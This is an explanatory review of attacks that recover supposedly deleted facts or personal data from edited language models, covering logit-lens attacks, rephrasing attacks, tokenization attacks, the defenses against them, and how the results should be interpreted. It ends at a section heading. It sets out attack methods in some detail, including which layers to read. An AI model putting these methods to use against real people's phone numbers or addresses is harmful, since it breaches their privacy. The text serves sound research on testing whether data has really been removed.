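# Extraction attacks that recover personal data after model editing

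## How personal data is stored, edited out and attacked

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, some of which contains real people's phone numbers, email addresses and other details, and they can sometimes reproduce these details exactly. To prevent this, a developer could retrain the model from scratch on cleaned data, but that is expensive, so many researchers look for ways to change the trained model instead. Unlearning is any change to a trained model meant to make it behave as if it had not seen certain data. Model editing is one way to attempt this. The developer changes selected weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, so that it answers particular prompts differently.

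A model edited to stop printing a phone number can still contain enough information for someone to recover it. Extraction attacks test for this by trying to get the deleted data back out of the edited model. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) recovered more than a third of the facts that an edit had apparently deleted from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. This is possible in large part because of how these models build up a prediction.

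### From hidden states to the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An email address usually takes up several tokens, so generating one takes several runs.

The models in this literature are transformers. A transformer computes a hidden state for each token: a vector, or long list of numbers, that passes up through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector outright; each one adds to it. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, write the hidden state after layer $l$ as

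$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $a^{l}$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The other term, $m^{l}$, comes from the feed-forward layer, which works on one token's vector at a time. Leaving out a rescaling step, the feed-forward layer computes

$$m^{l} = W\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,h^{l-1})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the hidden state into a longer vector, the simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns that into a vector of activations, and $W$ brings the result back to the original length. Most of the edits discussed below change $W$. After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the hidden state (the LayerNorm step) and multiplies it by the output matrix $U$. This gives one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

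$$p = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h^{L})\big)$$

The final hidden state is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward layers. Editing one feed-forward layer changes that layer's term in the sum and, indirectly, the terms that later layers compute from it. The terms from earlier layers stay the same.

### What it means to memorize an address

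Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, count a piece of personal information as memorized if prompting the model with some sequence from its training data makes it produce that information. They have the model choose the most probable token at every step. They distinguish memorization from association, where the prompt comes from an attacker who has no access to the training data and typically knows only the owner's name.

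A model may contain an email address but fail to give it when asked by name. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training text included the emails of the Enron Corporation. Given the 200 tokens that precede an address in the training text, the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, completed 285 of 3,238 addresses correctly, or 8.8%. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, completed 1.1%. When the prompt was just "the email address of" followed by a name, the largest model got one address right. The best prompt that didn't include the preceding text imitated the header of a forwarded message and recovered 40 addresses, or 1.24%. A test of an edit that asks only by name can therefore miss most of the addresses the model still contains.

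Later models also memorize email addresses. In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) searched 15,000 sentences from the Pile, the public text collection used to train GPT-Neo and GPT-J. They found 205 email addresses memorized by Llama-3-8B and 288 memorized by GPT-J.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tested where the model GPT-2 XL stores public facts. The researchers gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the answer is Seattle. They added noise to the vectors for the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored different parts of the computation to their clean values. Over 1,000 statements, restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6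 for restoring attention outputs at the same token. This suggests that the model looks up facts about a subject in the middle feed-forward layers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, only speculate that a private person's phone number is stored in the same kind of place, and they build an editing method on that speculation.

People also have a legal right to deletion under Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR. They can have an organization erase their personal data when, for instance, they withdraw consent, though there are exceptions for things like freedom of expression. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it, whether directly or through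 queries, is insignificant.

### Switching off neurons, or rewriting a matrix

Multiplying $W$ by the vector of activations adds up the columns of $W$, each scaled by its activation. An activation together with its column is called a neuron. The crudest edit sets some activations to zero, which removes their columns from the sum. Wu and colleagues did this to BERT-base, a small model with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They scored every neuron by how strongly it contributed to the output of a private sequence, called the top scorers privacy neurons, and switched off about 200 of the roughly 37,000. This switches the neurons off for every prompt, and the more neurons Wu and colleagues switched off, the worse the model predicted ordinary text. Ashuach and colleagues instead leave the neurons on and rewrite their columns so that they no longer make the tokens of the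 address more likely.

The other form of editing treats $W$ as a lookup table. The vector of activations that reaches $W$ is a key, $k$, which encodes the subject ("Space Needle"), and the product $Wk$ is the value that the layer adds to the hidden state in response. To change the answer, the editor picks a new value $v^{*}$ and looks for a change $\Delta W$ such that

$$(W + \Delta W)\,k = v^{*}$$

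Many changes would satisfy this equation. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng, Bau and colleagues, chooses the one that least alters the layer's responses to other keys. The resulting $\Delta W$ has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a column vector and a row vector. ROME computes the key by averaging activations over many short random texts that end with the subject's name, so that the key does not depend on one particular sentence. It finds $v^{*}$ by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. The edit modifies one feed-forward layer.

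MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, spreads the same kind of change over several layers (3 to 8 in their GPT-J experiments), each of which contributes a roughly equal share. It can write thousands of facts at once, but with so many keys it no longer satisfies the equation exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the equation as a strict constraint, while MEMIT fits it by least squares. MEMIT remains a standard point of comparison, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses it to represent methods that first locate a fact and then edit it.

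These edits do well on the usual tests. After MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases, and its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed. But the tests come from a setting where the editor wants to install a new answer, and in deletion there is none. Patil and colleagues therefore had to adapt the methods, for example by steering the model towards the meaningless reply "dummy" or by lowering the probability of the true answer.

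The equation also gives little assurance that a phone number has been removed, because it sets only one layer's output for one key. A reworded prompt produces a somewhat different key, and averaging over random texts helps but doesn't guarantee that the edit will still apply. Other layers may have already added the same information to the hidden state, and the equation doesn't constrain them.

### The logit lens

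An attacker who has the weights need not wait for the last layer. The hidden state at layer $l$ has the same length as the final one, so the output matrix can multiply either. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the technique from the sum described earlier: set to zero everything that the remaining layers would have added. That leaves

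$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{l}) = U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h^{l})$$

which is one score per token, computed from the state of things at layer $l$. Doing this at every layer shows the prediction taking shape. It works as well as it does because each layer only adds to the vector, so that early and late hidden states share much the same coordinates. Patil and colleagues often saw a "deleted" answer among the top tokens in the middle of an edited model and gone by the end, and they built two attacks on that observation.

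The lens shows information present in a layer, which may differ from what the model will output, because later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. *PatchLens* (2026) gives this standard warning to researchers who use the lens to explain a model. The difference hardly matters for extraction, because an attacker who finds the right email address at layer 10 has it even if later layers would have overwritten it.

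The opposite error, in which information is present but doesn't show up as a top token, is more serious here. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for several models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In more than half of BLOOM's layers, the lens's top guess was often just the input token. Their tuned lens, which trains a small linear correction for each layer, does much better on the same hidden states. So when a logit lens attack finds nothing, the edit may have worked, or the lens may work poorly on that model.

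### What the attacker can see, and how many guesses count

Reading hidden states requires white-box access, which means the attacker has the model's weights and can also retrain it. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the generated text, as an ordinary chatbot user does. With gray-box access, the attacker also sees the scores for possible next tokens, which some commercial interfaces return, but doesn't have the weights. An attack that works with less access also works with more, so an edit that withstands only black-box attacks may be enough for a hosted service but useless for a model that the developer intends to publish.

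Experiments also differ in how many guesses they allow. Earlier work on extraction mostly counted an attack as successful only if it produced the right answer in one shot. Patil and colleagues let the attacker collect a set of candidates and call the size of that set the attack budget, $B$. Their measure is the share of items whose true answer is among the $B$ candidates. With $N$ items, where $y_i$ is the true answer to item $i$ and $C_i$ the set of candidates for it,

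$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \in C_i\,], \qquad |C_i| = B$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if it is not. An attack that lists 20 candidates for each of 500 deleted facts, and has the right one on 100 of the lists, scores 20% at $B = 20$.

Patil and colleagues give three reasons for counting an attack as successful when the correct answer is anywhere on the attacker's list of candidates. First, the attacker may be able to check guesses, as when a system allows several attempts at a password. Second, the attacker may not need to know which candidate is right, since someone who wants to harass a person can write to ten possible email addresses. Third, the attacker may be a data owner or regulator who already knows the answer and is checking whether the deletion worked. A person who asked for a work address to be deleted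 would not be reassured if a simple procedure reliably put it on a list of twenty.

These seem like good reasons, but a larger budget also makes the score harder to interpret, because it helps someone who is merely guessing. How much it helps depends on the item, but AttackSuccess@B treats all items alike. Twenty blind guesses at a one-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 succeed 0.04% of the time. If the question asks for a country, twenty sensible guesses will often include the right one without any model. For a random ten-digit phone number, the chance of success with twenty guesses is one in 500 million.

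### The address that anyone could guess

If an edited model tells an attacker that the address of Jane Smith, an Enron employee, is jane.smith@enron.com, the edit may have failed. It is equally possible that the model guessed the address from the way companies usually form them, which it could do without ever having seen hers. Huang and colleagues excluded all addresses at Enron's own domain from their experiment for this reason. Nearly all of them follow the pattern first name, dot, last name, and predicting them would have made the analysis "meaningless". Many addresses at other domains could also be guessed. When the prompt supplied the domain and five example addresses from it, the largest GPT-Neo model got 37.1% of the addresses right, while a simple rule for combining names got 46.9%.

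The natural remedy is to compare the edited model with one that never saw the data. An edit achieves *removal* if no attack recovers the data from the edited model better than from the model that never saw it. It achieves *suppression* if the edited model no longer outputs the data when asked, but some attack still recovers it better than from the other model. If both models produce Jane Smith's address equally often, the recovery is not evidence against the edit, and no change to what the model memorized would help her.

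Retraining a large model without one person's data is usually impractical, so researchers look for simpler comparisons. Huang and colleagues tested their best name-only prompt on equal numbers of addresses that were and were not in the training text. The success rates were 1.24% and 0.19%, respectively. Guessing therefore explains some of the hits, but training on those addresses explains most of them.

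Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, reach a more sceptical conclusion using a different control. They tested multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. For each item, they measured how much of the answer already appeared in the prompt, using the longest run of characters the two shared. When the largest model was prompted with the text preceding an email address, the overlap averaged 0.90 for the addresses it recovered and 0.50 for those it did not. Recovery was close to zero for items with an overlap below 0.5. In many of the successful recoveries of phone numbers, which should be hard to guess, the prompt already contained a fax number or extension that differed by a digit or two. Luo and colleagues object in particular to editing studies that start from "leaked" addresses without testing whether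 the model had memorized them.

The study's strict control could mislead because an address can be both easy to guess and memorized, and a filter on overlap discards these addresses along with those that are only easy to guess. The study also examined only model outputs, so its near-zero rates are weak evidence of what an attacker with access to the weights might find.

The phone-number experiment of Wu and colleagues comes closer to the comparison the definitions require, because it includes a BERT model that never trained on the Enron emails. Their measure, exposure, rises by one point each time a number's rank among all possible numbers halves, so higher exposure means easier extraction. It averaged 15.74 in the model trained on the emails, 9.78 after the edit, and 1.58 in the model that never saw them. The edit made the numbers much harder to extract, but they were still far easier to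 extract than from the model without the data, so the result counts as suppression. The comparison is imperfect because the model that never saw the emails was also worse at predicting Enron text of every kind. The ideal comparison would be with a model trained on all the emails with only the twenty phone numbers removed.

Even with a comparison model, removal is harder to establish than suppression, because removal means that no possible attack can recover the data, and an experiment can run only a few attacks. A single attack that recovers more of the data from the edited model than from the comparison model shows that the data is still there. If all the attacks fail, the data may be gone, or the researchers may not have tried the attack that would find it.

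## Reading deleted answers from the intermediate layers of GPT-J

Patil and colleagues released their study as a preprint in September 2023 and presented it at the 2024 ICLR conference. To their knowledge, nobody had used these techniques before to attack a language model edited specifically to remove information. In the white-box half of the study, they used the logit lens to look for answers in the middle layers of models that no longer output those answers.

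### Public facts in place of private data

Patil and colleagues deleted public facts, which stood in for personal data. The facts came from CounterFact, a standard model-editing test set of statements to complete, and zsRE, a set of short questions and answers based on Wikipedia. In the paper's example, the prompt is "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" and the deleted answer is "Spain". The researchers chose facts with one-token answers because it is easy to check whether such an answer appears on a list of candidates.

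The experiments used only facts with single-token answers that GPT-J could already produce. The right answer had to appear in the model's generated text, which happened for 34% of the single-token facts in CounterFact and 25% of those in zsRE. The model also had to give the answer a probability of at least 0.02, since otherwise there would be little to delete. That left 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE.

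In each experiment, the researchers deleted one fact with ROME or MEMIT, then attacked the resulting model. ROME changed layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and MEMIT changed layers 5 to 7. Deleting a single fact is probably easier than deleting hundreds from the same model, so this set-up, if anything, favors the editing methods.

To check that an edit had worked in the ordinary sense, Patil and colleagues computed a rewrite score. For an edit that lowers the probability of the true answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the score is

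$$1 - \frac{p(y \mid x; M^{*})}{p(y \mid x; M)}$$

where $M$ is the original model and $M^{*}$ the edited one. A score of 1, or 100%, means that the answer has lost all of its probability. The researchers also measured the damage to other knowledge, using 100 random facts after each edit and, for CounterFact, "neighboring" facts that share the deleted fact's relation and answer. If the edit deletes the country of one Spanish university, the model should still be able to place another one in Spain.

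Public facts differ from private phone numbers in ways that could raise or lower the attack's success rate. A phone number takes several tokens, and an attacker has to get all of them right. The preprint suggests that the lens could recover them one at a time, but the experiments didn't test this. A public fact may also appear in thousands of training documents and a private number in only a few, so the model may store the two differently. People can also often guess a public fact. The success rates below therefore show how well these edits hide facts stored in the model, but they are a poor estimate of how often the same attack would expose someone's phone number.

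### Two attacks built on the logit lens

Write $D^{(\ell)}$ for the probabilities that the logit lens gives at layer $\ell$, one for each token that might come next after the prompt. The Head Projection attack takes the $k$ most probable tokens at each layer in a chosen set of layers $L$ and puts them all on the list of candidates:

$$C_{\text{HP}} = \bigcup_{\ell \in L} \text{top-}k\big(D^{(\ell)}\big)$$

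This uses a budget of $B = k|L|$, where $|L|$ is the number of layers in the set. Some tokens will appear at several layers, so the list may contain fewer than $B$ different tokens.

The Probability Delta attack looks at how the probabilities change between one layer and the next. If the answer becomes likely in the middle of the network and then disappears, it has to rise sharply at some point and fall sharply at another. The attack collects the tokens that rise and fall the most:

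$$C_{\text{PD}} = \bigcup_{\ell \in L} \text{top-}k\big(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\big) \,\cup\, \text{bottom-}k\big(D^{(\ell+1)} - D^{(\ell)}\big)$$

An invented example shows how the two differ. Suppose that a small model with six layers has learned that the Lindqvist Museum, which doesn't exist, is in Turku. Its developer edits it to reply "dummy" to the prompt "The Lindqvist Museum is in". The logit lens might then give these made-up probabilities, with what remains going in tiny amounts to other tokens:

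| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Turku | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| dummy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Someone who sees only the output has no reason to think of Turku. A Head Projection attack with $k = 2$ on layers 3 and 4 succeeds because it collects "the" and "a" from layer 3 and "the" and "Turku" from layer 4. With $k = 1$ it would collect only "the" and fail. The Probability Delta attack can succeed with a single guess. Between layers 2 and 3, the probability of "Turku" rises by 0.15, far more than that of any other token, while the probabilities of "the" and "a" fall. "Turku" also has the largest fall between layers 4 and 5, at 0.17. Common words often rank high in the middle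 layers because they could follow almost any prompt, and ranking tokens by their change in probability filters many of them out.

Patil and colleagues tuned both attacks on a separate set of 100 facts. For GPT-J, the best Head Projection attack with a budget of 20 took four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21. The best Probability Delta attack took the two tokens whose probability rose most at each of ten layers (8, 9 and 16 to 23) and ignored those whose probability fell. Tuning requires facts whose answers the attacker already knows, but these are easy to get, since anyone with the weights can delete some public facts from the model and check where the answers appear in the intermediate layers.

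### How much the attacks recovered

The first test used an edit a developer might make, in which ROME trains GPT-J to answer "dummy". With 20 guesses, the Probability Delta attack recovered 38% of the deleted CounterFact answers and Head Projection recovered 37%. With one guess, Probability Delta recovered 18%. A black-box attack, which reworded the prompt and sampled the model's replies, reached 29%. Allowing more than 20 guesses hardly helped any of the attacks. The researchers' conference slides give the 38% figure for only 10 guesses, so recovery may level off even sooner.

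The rewrite score for these edits averaged 99.6%, so they had worked almost perfectly by the usual measure. But the editing objective only requires the output to change, so an edit can meet it even if the answer still builds up in layers 17 to 21 and the remaining layers then cancel it. The lens can't show whether the surviving information entered the hidden state before layer 6 or whether later layers added it again from other tokens in the prompt.

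MEMIT did worse than ROME with the same "dummy" objective. Head Projection recovered 67% of the answers on CounterFact and 89% (402 of 454) on zsRE. Patil and colleagues raise the possibility that spreading an edit over several layers is a mistake, but they also point out that the MEMIT edits may simply have been weaker. On CounterFact, MEMIT had a rewrite score of 87.5%, against 99.6% for ROME, and lowered accuracy on neighboring facts by 1.0 point, against 3.8 for ROME. A fair test would have adjusted the two methods to do equal damage to neighboring facts before comparing them.

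The main results don't show how often the attacks succeed on an unedited model, but a failed experiment in the appendix gives a close estimate. The researchers combined one of their new defenses with constrained fine-tuning, which trains one weight matrix in small steps and limits how much it can change. The rewrite score was 0.00% and the model lost no accuracy on other facts, so the edit had evidently done nothing. On this practically unedited GPT-J, Head Projection found 99.3% of the answers and Probability Delta found 96.9%. So the attacks find nearly all the answers when no edit hides them, and the edit toward "dummy" with ROME hid about three-fifths of them.

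### Changing what the edit aims for

ROME and MEMIT determine which weights change. The developer also has to choose an objective, which says what the change should achieve, and Patil and colleagues treat each objective as a defense that either method can carry out. Three of their defenses concern only the model's output:

- Empty Response raises the probability $p(d \mid x; M)$ of a harmless reply $d$, such as "dummy".
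- Fact Erasure lowers the probability $p(y \mid x; M)$ of the true answer and doesn't specify a replacement.
- Error Injection raises the probability $p(y^{*} \mid x; M)$ of a particular false answer $y^{*}$.

The choice of harmless reply affects how often the attack succeeds. Head Projection's success rate against ROME rose from 37% to 55% when the reply was "I don't know" instead of "dummy". Error Injection is included only for comparison, since giving wrong answers to sensitive questions is undesirable.

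Two further defenses work against the lens itself. The Head Projection defense shares its name with the attack it is meant to stop. It tries to keep the answer out of the top $k$ tokens at each layer in a set $L$, by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \max\big(0,\; D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(\ell)}_{k} + m\big)$$

Here $D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}}$ is the lens probability of the true answer, $D^{(\ell)}_{k}$ is that of the $k$-th ranked token, and $m$ is a safety margin. Once the answer's probability is at least $m$ below the $k$-th token's, the layer contributes nothing to the loss, so lowering the answer's probability further at that layer does not reduce the loss.

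The Max-Entropy defense makes the lens as uninformative as possible. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the edit maximizes the average over the chosen layers:

$$-\frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \sum_{y \in V} D^{(\ell)}_{y} \log D^{(\ell)}_{y}$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. In the ideal case every token would be equally likely at every layer, and the attacker's list would be random.

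Both defenses change the same weights as before and add a requirement about what happens in later layers. Both also include the Fact Erasure objective, according to the published code's instructions, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Information Deletion Attacks and Defenses* (2023). Comparing them with plain Fact Erasure therefore shows what the extra requirement adds. The table gives the percentage of answers each attack recovered from GPT-J with 20 guesses, with Head Projection first and Probability Delta second.

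| Defense | ROME, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Response | 36.8 / 37.7 | 67.1 / 72.6 | 36.8 / 59.1 | 88.6 / 88.1 |
| Fact Erasure | 22.2 / 25.4 | 39.2 / 46.2 | 41.4 / 43.8 | 42.5 / 42.1 |
| Error Injection | 99.2 / 99.8 | 98.6 / 98.8 | 20.7 / 45.1 | 89.7 / 80.6 |
| Head Projection defense | 4.4 / 20.3 | 19.4 / 38.3 | 31.3 / 56.8 | 53.5 / 72.5 |
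| Max-Entropy | 1.7 / 2.4 | 34.2 / 39.0 | 2.9 / 2.4 | 39.9 / 38.1 |

Max-Entropy with ROME gave the best results. On CounterFact, Head Projection recovered only 10 of the 587 answers and Probability Delta 14. The method did no more damage to other knowledge than Fact Erasure alone, lowering accuracy on neighboring facts by 6.3 points compared with 8.7. With MEMIT, however, Max-Entropy was only slightly better than Fact Erasure, leaving 34% and 39% of the answers recoverable. Max-Entropy also didn't help against the rewording attack, which still succeeded 28% of the time on CounterFact with ROME.

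The Head Projection defense works fairly well on CounterFact against the attack it was built for, but much less well against Probability Delta. The invented example shows how this can happen. If the defense holds Turku at 0.12 in layers 3 and 4, Turku stays out of the top two at both layers but still gains 0.10 between layers 2 and 3, more than any other token. Max-Entropy leaves less room for this because no token can rise by much in a nearly flat distribution. On zsRE, the Head Projection defense did worse against Probability Delta than Fact Erasure alone, at 56.8% versus 43.8% with ROME and 72.5% versus 42.1% with MEMIT. Testing only with the Head Projection attack on CounterFact would have missed these weaknesses.

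Error Injection has the most erratic results. On CounterFact, both attacks recovered the true answer about 99% of the time, roughly as often as from the practically unedited model. This is plausible, since the objective promotes a false answer without directly suppressing the true one. But on zsRE with ROME, Head Projection found only 20.7% of the true answers, fewer than for any defense other than Max-Entropy. Probability Delta found 45.1%, and with MEMIT instead of ROME, Head Projection found 89.7%. Patil and colleagues don't explain the low figure. Since it depends on one combination of dataset, editing method and attack, it is not good evidence that false answers protect true ones.

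The rewrite score does not reflect these differences. For ROME on CounterFact, all five defenses have rewrite scores between 99.3% and 99.7%, while Head Projection's success rate against them ranges from 1.7% to 99.2%.

Even the best figures somewhat overstate how well the defenses work, because the defender knew which layers the attacker would read. For GPT-J, the two layer-based defenses covered layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28, which include every layer that either attack used. The paper lists one set of attack layers per model, so the attacks don't seem to have adapted to the defenses. An attacker who knew about Max-Entropy could try layers 10 to 15, which it doesn't cover, or replace the logit lens with the tuned lens. One fixed attack recovered the 1.7%, and a more determined attacker might do better.

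### Llama-2, GPT2-XL and later models

The appendix repeats the CounterFact experiments on Llama-2-7B and GPT2-XL, and the ranking of the defenses changes. On Llama-2 with ROME, both layer-based defenses worked well. Against the Head Projection defense, the Head Projection attack recovered 3.4% of the answers and Probability Delta recovered 4.7%. Against Max-Entropy, the two attacks recovered 3.1% and 4.6%. The weakness against Probability Delta therefore isn't universal. But the edits lowered accuracy by about 17 points on neighboring facts and more than 3 points on random ones, whereas the GPT-J edits had lowered it by less than 1. According to the preprint, ROME was less effective on Llama-2 than on GPT-J. Some of the apparent protection could come from the general harm to the model.

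On GPT2-XL, neither layer-based defense helped against Probability Delta. With ROME, the attack recovered 41% of the answers under either defense, about the same as with Fact Erasure alone. With MEMIT, it recovered 61% under Max-Entropy and 42% under Fact Erasure, so adding Max-Entropy, which had worked so well on GPT-J, made the attack more successful. Across the three models, the same defense against the same attack left between 2% and 61% of the answers recoverable, and nothing in the study would let a developer predict the figure for a new model.

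Some of the same researchers later tested the defenses on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2024, *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*). They deleted the answers to 500 questions, using a small fine-tuning edit similar in form to ROME's. This time the Head Projection defense worked best. The Head Projection attack recovered 3.6% of the answers against it, and the Probability Delta attack recovered 13.3%. The same two attacks recovered 18.5% and 18.1% against Max-Entropy, and 77.7% and 93.0% against Empty Response. The researchers also tried a third attack, which looks for tokens whose probability changes at sharply different rates from layer to layer. It did no better than Probability Delta, perhaps because taking differences twice obscures the signal.

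The editing method, the model and the kind of question all changed between the two studies, so it's hard to say why the ranking of the two layer-based defenses reversed. In both studies, the two defenses usually beat Empty Response by a wide margin. A developer who wants to publish a model's weights has good reason to include the middle layers in the objective, and should then test several versions on that model.

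Old answers can still be recovered with more recent models and editing methods. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B. Their attack keeps the wording of the prompt but changes how it is split into tokens, so that "phone number" might become "phon", "e nu" and "mber". People running the model on their own computers can do this, but a hosted service normally splits the prompt for them. After MEMIT replaced CounterFact answers in Llama-3, 50.3% of random alternative splits brought back the old answer. With AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to avoid disturbing other facts, 47.3% did.

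The full attack in that study also uses a middle layer, but to choose cuts. It compares hidden states a third of the way up the network and selects cuts whose hidden state is similar, but not too similar, to the normal one. If the two are nearly identical, the edit will probably still apply, and if they are very different, the model may fail to recall the fact. The attack then ranks the answers other than the edited one by how often they appear. Averaged over all models, datasets and methods, the original answer ranked first 60.9% of the time and in the top five 74.5% of the time. Most of these edits installed a new answer, so the nearest comparison in the GPT-J experiments is Error Injection.

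### What a trace in a middle layer proves

When the lens shows "Spain" at layer 19, the attacker has the deleted answer, but the edit may still have removed what the model had learned about the university. The answer may be a guess, as with Jane Smith's address, and Patil and colleagues had no comparison model trained without those facts.

A model that had never read about the Autonomous University of Madrid would still know that Madrid is in Spain. In the paper's illustration, the lens's top tokens include "Madrid", "Spain", "Catalonia" and "Barcelona", as you would expect from a model guessing from the university's name. An edit that removed "Spain" from this list would have to make the model worse at an inference unrelated to the deleted fact.

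Guessing could hardly explain the 99% success rate on CounterFact after Error Injection, especially since the rate is the same for the practically unedited model. It is also an unlikely explanation for the 89% rate for MEMIT on zsRE. These edits suppressed the answers without removing them. The 22% that Head Projection recovers after Fact Erasure with ROME is much more ambiguous, because a model that had never seen the facts might come close to that with 20 guesses at a country, a language or a city.

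The researchers discarded the facts behind the single-token CounterFact prompts that GPT-J failed to answer, about two-thirds of the total. They could easily have run the attacks on these facts as a control, to measure how often the right answer appears among the candidates when the model doesn't know it. The result would probably have underestimated the contribution of guessing, because the facts that GPT-J gets right will include many of the easily guessed ones, but it would have given a rough lower limit.

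The same reasoning applies to Max-Entropy's 1.7%. A model that had never been trained on the facts would quite possibly score higher, since some of its plausible outputs could be correct. A lower score is still compatible with removal, because the definition requires only that attacks do no better than they would on such a model. But it might reveal the edit. A model with no training data about a museum would still give place names a high probability after "is in", so an almost flat distribution over the vocabulary would suggest that someone had tampered with that prompt. This wouldn't give the attacker the answer, but it would show which prompt to attack harder.

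The missing comparison also concerns the later layers. *TULIP* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, divides the computation of an answer into two stages. The model first forms the answer in its hidden state, and from some boundary onward the remaining layers only read it out. The study compares a model that learned a fact with one that never did, and finds that their layers after the boundary read out the answer equally well. The model that never learned the fact lacks the ability to form the answer, so an unlearning method should remove that ability.

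This casts doubt on some experiments that move hidden states between models. If researchers insert a hidden state from an edited model into the original model and the deleted answer comes out, the original model's later layers may have supplied it, because that model still stores the fact. The logit lens avoids this problem because it skips the later layers. If "Spain" ranks high at layer 19, the edited model has already formed the answer by that layer, whether from memory or by inference. An edit that leaves this stage alone and only stops the last few layers from reading out the answer does the opposite of what *TULIP* recommends.

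The study also found that the boundary varies widely between deleted tokens, which is another reason for caution when the lens finds nothing. The GPT-J attacks read the same layers for every fact, chosen because they worked best on average over 100 examples, and some answers may have been easier to read in other layers.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) includes the missing comparison in its measure, the Unlearning Depth Score. The measure uses three models: one trained on all the data, the same model after unlearning, and one trained only on the retain set (the data to keep), which represents perfect deletion. It transfers hidden states between models to see how much of the forget set (the data to delete) is still recoverable. For answers of more than one token, it supplies the correct earlier tokens and scores each next one in turn. It scores only names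 and other specifics, because a model can predict stock phrases without having learned the fact. The measure requires a model trained without the data in question. Researchers can produce one when they control the training set, but none exists for GPT-J and the facts in CounterFact.

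## Asking for the deleted answer in other words

Someone who uses a model through a chatbot can't read its middle layers but can ask for the same fact in many ways. The black-box attack of Patil and colleagues automates this. A separate paraphrasing model rewrites the deleted prompt $R$ times, and the attacker samples $S$ answers from the edited model to each version:

$$C_{\text{Rephrase}} = \bigcup_{r=1}^{R} \{\hat{y}_s \sim P(y \mid x_r; M^{*})\}_{s=1}^{S}$$

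Here $x_r$ is the $r$-th rewording, and the budget is $B = RS$. On the 100 facts set aside for tuning, the attack did best with four rewordings and five answers to each.

The attack relies on rewordings whose keys the edit hardly affects. Random sampling also helps the attacker, because an answer the model gives only occasionally can still get onto the list.

After ROME edited GPT-J to reply "dummy", the rewording attack recovered 29.0% of the CounterFact answers, fewer than Head Projection did. But the rewording attack recovered only 75.8% even from the practically unedited GPT-J in the failed fine-tuning experiment. The ROME edit therefore hid about three-fifths of the answers it could otherwise find, about the same share as for Head Projection.

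The rewording attack still succeeded 27.9% of the time against Max-Entropy, which had nearly stopped the lens attacks. Max-Entropy's objective covers only the original prompt. The rewording attack had its lowest success rate, 20.1%, against Error Injection, even though the lens attacks recovered nearly every answer under that defense. A developer who tested defenses against only one of these attacks could easily choose a defense that fails against the other.

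The results also vary between models. With ROME, under the five defenses discussed so far, the attack recovered 51% to 56% of the answers from Llama-2 but only 3% to 6% from GPT2-XL. After MEMIT with Empty Response, it recovered 50% from GPT2-XL, so that model could answer many of the reworded prompts. The ROME edits therefore seem to have carried over to other wordings in GPT2-XL.

The researchers gave the paraphrasing model the whole sentence, including the answer, kept the versions that still ended with the answer, and cut off that last word. An attacker who doesn't know that the university is in Spain can't do this, and may end up with worse prompts. The 29% therefore applies most directly to a data owner or regulator checking a deletion, who would already know the answer.

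### How small leaks add up

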